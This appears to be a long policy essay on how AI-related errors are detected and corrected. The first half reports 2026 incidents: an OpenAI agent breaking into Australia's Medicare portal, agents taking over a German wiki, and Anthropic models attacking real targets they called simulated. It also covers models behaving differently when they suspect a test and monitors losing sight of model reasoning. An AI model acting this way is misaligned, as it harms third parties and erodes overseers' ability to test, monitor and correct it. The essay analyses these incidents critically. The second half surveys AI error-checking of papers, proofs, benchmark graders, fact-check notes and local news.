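The Medicare breach is the easiest to follow because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented this by 12 August, after reviewing past runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach four days later.

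OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The government then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office. How long detection took depends on who could act on the discovery. OpenAI could have changed its tests in August, but only Services Australia could repair the portal, and it did not confirm the flaw until 88 days after the breach. Someone with worse intentions could have used the same flaw in the meantime.

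The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). The harm seems to have been small. Albanese said the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). But the case shows that even a true and specific warning can be delayed when it is sent to the wrong inbox.

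### What outsiders found, and what developers missed

Outsiders exposed at least one episode that OpenAI had not made public. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, so they did not need OpenAI's logs. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such cases. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) reports that Reuters had also covered the story before OpenAI responded.

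OpenAI published the first six reports under the new framework on 16 September, and was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). So public criticism seems to have improved disclosure within two weeks, although OpenAI may already have been planning some of these changes.

Anthropic's earlier search, which used AI to check about 141,000 test runs, missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. The company found that incident in August while assembling records to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

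A search that large is somewhat reassuring, but Claude may share blind spots with the Claude models whose transcripts it reviewed. The search did rediscover four known incidents, which is a useful check, but Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like. Anthropic also tested some new monitors on the first three incidents, and one type would have missed the worst of them.

The company's explanation changed too. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. People who read only the first announcement would know that something had gone wrong but would misunderstand the cause.

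### An assessment without most of its best evidence

METR's study of Anthropic's research tested how far an outsider can check a developer's reports about itself. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI development. Faster development makes a delay in detecting failures matter more. If models improve twice as fast, a seven-month delay covers as much progress as fourteen months used to.

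METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

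Readers cannot judge that conclusion properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable concern, since publishing the details could speed up the race that makes oversight difficult. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same access might have reached a different figure.

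The agreement did let METR share its main conclusions, reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Heavy redaction is also avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

Private access also let METR compare Anthropic's public report with its private version. In the public report, released in August, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public statement was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.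 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR depends on developers for access, and it acknowledges that they also give it free use of their models. It took no payment from Anthropic for this work. A harsh evaluator could lose its access, but there is no obvious sign that this risk has made METR timid. In May, METR (2026) had publicly judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

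### Models that are harder to monitor

Developers and testers often use one AI model to monitor another by having it read the second model's actions and written reasoning. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight*, which drew on 25 interviews with experts, that such oversight could weaken. In December, AISI published results from its tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

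If a monitor misses what a model did, investigators may have no reason to open the log, which affects the recording step of error correction. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI stresses that oversight matters because developers cannot yet guarantee that models will behave as intended. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that developers have seen similar trends and that AISI still considers monitoring useful.

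Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic's own audits used a stricter measure, counting only cases in which the suspicion appeared to influence a choice the model made, and found a rate of 43 per cent, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models (Cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

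Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of tasks when it thinks they are real and in 1 per cent when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96 per cent of the time, testers will measure a rate of about 1.2 per cent, less than a quarter of the rate in real use. Tests could also overstate the rate, because a model that thinks nobody can get hurt may behave worse than it would in real use. In Anthropic's simulated version of its worst incident, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. cheema complains that Anthropic does not report whether suspicion makes behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for this effect.

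A model's stated belief that its situation isn't real is a poor excuse for bad behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated their own incident and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think it is in a simulation.

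### Legal duties to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition mainly covers death, injury, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that substantially increase catastrophic risk. A break-in at a statistics portal that injured nobody would probably not qualify. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials learn more from them than the public does.

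The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. Australia's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

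These deadlines generally start when a developer learns of an incident, so they don't apply to incidents it hasn't found. If a 15-day rule had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, which would have saved two weeks out of 83 days. Requiring monthly log searches could have saved more time if the searches had found the breach.

### Working channels or fragile ones

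The disclosures give some grounds for optimism. Anthropic published its first three incidents six days after finding them. OpenAI's latest case occurred on 6 October and was public by 16 October, a much shorter delay than for the cases from May and June. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI reported its own incident on 4 August. AISI then paused its riskiest security tests, tightened its controls and resumed most testing by October, as described in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), going from detection to remedy in about two months.

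One reason for pessimism is that developers found most of the incidents in records that only they held, and the victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Verma's *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) argues that developers moved quickly to contain their agents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the agents can do. Independent testers could fill part of the gap, but Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the speed of development and the cost of computing are making their work harder.

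Counting disclosures cannot settle the matter, because the number rises both when models misbehave more and when developers look harder. A better measure would be the share of outsider-discovered incidents that the developer had already published. The only clear case here is the wiki episode, which OpenAI had not published, and one case is far too few to estimate that share.

The pessimists have the stronger case about a lasting AI settlement. Anthropic had held the evidence of its first incidents since April but began looking for them only after a competitor disclosed a failure. It found the fourth incident while preparing records for an outside evaluator. If a single organisation ran all the most capable models, it would have no competitor to prompt such a search, and it could refuse outside evaluators unless the law gave them a right of access.

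## Uses of AI that bring errors to light

When Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts for Anthropic, nobody could tell how many incidents it had missed. Researchers who use AI to check scientific papers can estimate how many errors it misses by planting some in the papers. They also need to know how many of the AI's alarms are false, because an AI could catch every error by flagging every sentence, which wouldn't help them.

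### Mistakes in scientific papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, tested their checker, in which one copy of GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and another tried to weed out false alarms. It found 60 per cent of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted in copies of their own papers. They also examined 316 mistakes it reported in 60 published papers and confirmed 263, or 83 per cent.

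Most of the confirmed mistakes were small. The researchers judged 86 to be potentially substantive, meaning that they might change a result or mislead a reader. One paper, for example, had overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold. These 86 made up about a quarter of the checker's alarms. The share is probably lower for papers in general, because the researchers chose papers in which the checker had already reported a substantive mistake.

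The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper across 2,500 AI research papers. If its success rates were the same for all of these papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 real mistakes, and the checker would find 3.9 of them.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested models newer than GPT-5 on papers that estimate the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies. The best model in July 2026 found 99 per cent of the errors, whereas AI had missed more than two-thirds about eighteen months earlier. But the 99 per cent figure comes from papers with a single error, and detection got worse when a paper had several, as most seem to. They measured false alarms with an earlier model, so the study gives no false-alarm rate for the best one. The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to when a person could safely skip the check.

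Results for clinical research look just as strong. The Russian journalist Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, reports that 15 models found between 53 and 99 per cent of methodological errors, while human reviewers found about 27 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest. The article gives no false-alarm rate, and two other AI models did the marking.

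The same model supplied a widely shared list of 872 "major errors" in astrophysics. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that the astrophysicist Paul Torrey looked at a few of them. One was a paper's claim that simulations matched observations, which Torrey thought perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and so not an error. Durrett concludes that many of the listed errors are the AI's own and that experts have had to spend time correcting them. A few examples cannot establish what share of the 872 are false, but they show why a high detection rate is not enough.

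Weaker models can both raise false alarms and miss errors. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), Gemma 3 27B flagged "clear errors" in almost every article, and a spot check found that some of these were wrong and others trivial. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), Pixtral-Large caught 14 to 18 per cent of 145 errors when asked for an ordinary review and 25 per cent when told to verify the paper.

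Finding an error doesn't ensure that anyone corrects it. The mathematician Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers (*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, 2026). The AI flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. But he says mathematicians rarely correct such mistakes in public, so specialists may know a theorem is wrong while the published paper stays uncorrected.

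Mistakes are easier to fix before publication, and there are signs that authors are using AI to do this. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger, reports an AI search for counterexamples in mathematics papers posted online. The search found major errors in 5.95 per cent of 656 papers from before August 2026 and in 1.46 per cent of 137 papers from August and September. The second figure represents only two papers, but minor errors also fell, from 30 to 16 per cent. Colleagues have told Gehrunger that they now run drafts through AI before posting them, which could explain the fall. The true fall could be smaller, though, if the authors' AI and the search overlook the same kinds of error, because those errors would remain in the papers uncounted.

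### Proofs and programs

Mathematicians can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This is hard work, but AI has made it much faster. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom announced a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Experts needed months to check the 129 pages of the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

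Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Because Lean rejects a proof with a gap, the agents could not skip a step that the published articles had got wrong. Most of the problems they exposed were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes how the Lean version proves the theorem differently and has a page for errata. This error was corrected partly because Axiom could not finish the project otherwise.

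Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proofs suit AI because the proof checker rejects any nonsense a model writes, and the model tries again. People still have to make sure that the Lean statement means what they intended, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends further tests when AI has written the code.

A successful Lean proof can hide an error in the written proof it was translated from. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that an AI translating a proof may change its meaning to get it accepted. If the AI replaces a faulty step with a sound one, the Lean proof is correct but readers of the original article are still misled. A published list of errata, like the one Axiom promised, prevents this.

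A checker can often confirm a suspected software fault by running the program. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of the test programs that researchers use to grade AI models. An AI agent read each test program's code, looked for ways to fool it and wrote answers that should expose any fault it found. A second agent tried to refute the findings. The audit counted a fault only if the real test program then graded an answer wrongly. In one set of tests, 27 of 82 programs accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. In another, 36 of 106 gave full marks to a correct software fix with one piece removed. The audit may have missed other faults, but requiring a demonstration eliminated most false alarms.

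Even an unreliable AI is useful when a computer can check its alarms, because the computer can dismiss false ones quickly. Suppose an AI raises 1,000 alarms and 100 are real. A computer that needs a minute to test each one will finish in about 17 hours. If the alarms concern benefit claims and an official needs half a day to check each one, the work will take 500 working days.

AI can check only part of a policy this way. In Ana's case, it could compare her payslips with the income the agency used and find that 2,300 was not her normal pay. But showing that the rule caused people's debts still requires a comparison group, and there may be none if the rule changed for everyone at once. Even if the models that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested could find a mistake in a study of the rule, they could not supply comparison data that nobody had recorded. People may also disagree about what the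 rule was for.

### Notes on misleading posts

On the social network X, volunteers propose short notes that correct or add context to a post, and X displays a note if enough people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Since September 2025, AI programs have also been able to propose notes, but people still rate them.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI writers have helped raise the number of notes displayed each day by 86 per cent. The platform's own AI writer produced 52 per cent of the notes displayed in June 2026. On 42 per cent of the posts with a displayed note, no human had proposed one. Many of those posts might have gone uncorrected without AI, although some volunteers may have written nothing because an AI note was already there. Miller and colleagues work for SpaceXAI,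 which runs the writer they evaluated.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared 1,614 notes from their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same group of posts.

| Outcome on X | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed as helpful | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rejected as unhelpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| No decision | 85.8% | 77.9% |

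X displayed fewer of the AI notes, but they usually arrived later and so received fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness. The AI had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where a good correction might be especially valuable.

These ratings measure helpfulness rather than accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97 per cent of sampled notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that study predates AI writers. The platform's AI writer learns from what people previously rated helpful. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training AI to persuade tended to make its claims less accurate, so someone should repeat the accuracy study with AI notes.

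Posts spread less once a note is displayed. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 per cent on average. Both studies covered notes from before AI writers joined. AI might increase the benefit by proposing notes sooner. When the platform's AI and another writer both proposed a note on a post, the AI was first 60 per cent of the time.

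### Searching council meetings

Local reporters don't have time to watch every public meeting. CJR's *The Rise of AI Local News* (2025) describes two friends in a small town in Maine who could watch its council online but could not keep up with the amount of material. Several newsrooms now use AI to search meeting transcripts. Minnesota Public Radio News monitors 250 local governments this way, according to Current's *Building audience trust*.

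AI tools have helped newsrooms find stories. At the broadcaster Connecticut Public, an AI monitor flagged unusual spending decisions in a finance board discussion that had seemed routine. Local Media Association's *How Connecticut Public used AI to uncover more local stories* (2026) reports that the monitor's tips led to two of the broadcaster's most popular stories of the year. The San Francisco Chronicle credits its own tool with dozens of stories that the newspaper might otherwise have missed or found much later.

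This is weaker evidence than the tests on papers and notes. The newsrooms chose their own successes and don't report how many tips were useless or how many stories were missed. Popularity also doesn't show that a council changed anything. A publisher with several newsrooms could test the tool by giving it to half of them at random, then counting the problems each group reported and the decisions that officials reversed.

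OpenAI describes an Arizona news outlet, The Beam, that made chatbots for searching school-board meetings. A student tested their accuracy by asking each one four questions and comparing the answers with the transcripts. She found no invented quotations, but the chatbots sometimes presented an older meeting as the most recent one. A reporter could catch that mistake by opening the video.

A transcript also contains only what people said into a microphone. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Participatory Journalism and Its Potential in AI-Assisted Local News* recommends combining AI with programmes such as Documenters in Chicago, which pays residents to attend meetings and take notes.

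### Helping people agree on what has failed

A well-reported problem may still go uncorrected if people disagree about what a policy should achieve. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, to help groups find common ground. Participants write down their opinions. One AI model drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how strongly each participant would endorse them. The participants then criticise the leading statement, and the system revises it.

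The tests involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's statements, a modest lead over the human mediators. The revised statements also included criticisms from the minority. Including them matters for error correction because a summary of majority opinion could easily leave out the few people whom a policy had harmed.

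The Habermas Machine does not check whether participants' claims are true. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) leaves the job of providing trustworthy information to other systems or human moderators. A group could therefore agree on a statement that rests on a shared mistake. The experiments measured which statements people preferred, and no public body had to act on those statements.

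Getting people to take part may be difficult too. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* cites a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped run it. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that AI reduces the mediator's work but not the participants', who must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

### When AI detection leads to correction

AI needs records to search. Council tools work because the meetings are public. Before AI, the Maine friends had access to records but not enough time to search them, and AI can search them faster. It could not have helped Justin Warren, who after five years was still waiting for most of the 12 Robodebt documents he had requested.

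People also need to check the AI's findings with a method that does not share its mistakes. Lean does this for proofs, much as satellites provided a separate check on China's pollution monitors. A second AI model is a worse check, as *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using AI in economic theory, also warns.

Freedom to publish lets others correct the checker as well as the system it checked. Torrey could dispute the astrophysics alarms because they were public. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). If the agency's own AI found the fault in Ana's top-up and nobody outside the agency saw the result, officials could ignore it, as Centrelink's managers ignored Colleen Taylor.

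Finally, somebody has to respond to the errors that are found. X's rules do this unusually well, because a note appears on a post once the note's ratings are good enough, whether or not the person who wrote the post agrees. Mathematics journals and most governments have no such rule. A law could require an agency to suspend an automated rule whenever a random recheck found that more than a certain share of its decisions were wrong. This would shift the burden onto officials to justify continuing the rule.

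### Who controls the tools

AI helps critics a lot where the records are already open. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the lowest price of detecting half the errors in a policy paper fell about 90-fold in a year, and that combinations made up largely of models anyone can download were very cost-effective. A small charity could now afford to check the study behind a government's new benefit rule.

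Where governments hold the records, they gain more from AI than outsiders do. The benefits agency can search three million claimants' accounts, while the charity sees only the people who come to it for help. Better AI would widen this gap unless the law gave outsiders access to the data, with safeguards for privacy.

Critics may also depend on tools they don't control. The Chronicle's tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the newspaper relied on a company it might need to investigate. The nonprofit broadcaster American Public Media (2025) bought LocalLens, which Minnesota Public Radio News uses, so journalists have more say over that tool. X has published the code for its note-scoring system and its AI writer, so outsiders can examine both, but the company still runs the platform and could change the rules.

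Powerful people can use error detection against their critics, too. Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported at least one mistake in 99 per cent of the papers it checked, so a minister who wants to discredit a damaging study can expect AI to find something wrong with it. A list of ten real but trivial mistakes may persuade people to ignore a sound conclusion. To resist this, editors and members of parliament would have to ask whether correcting the mistakes would change the result.
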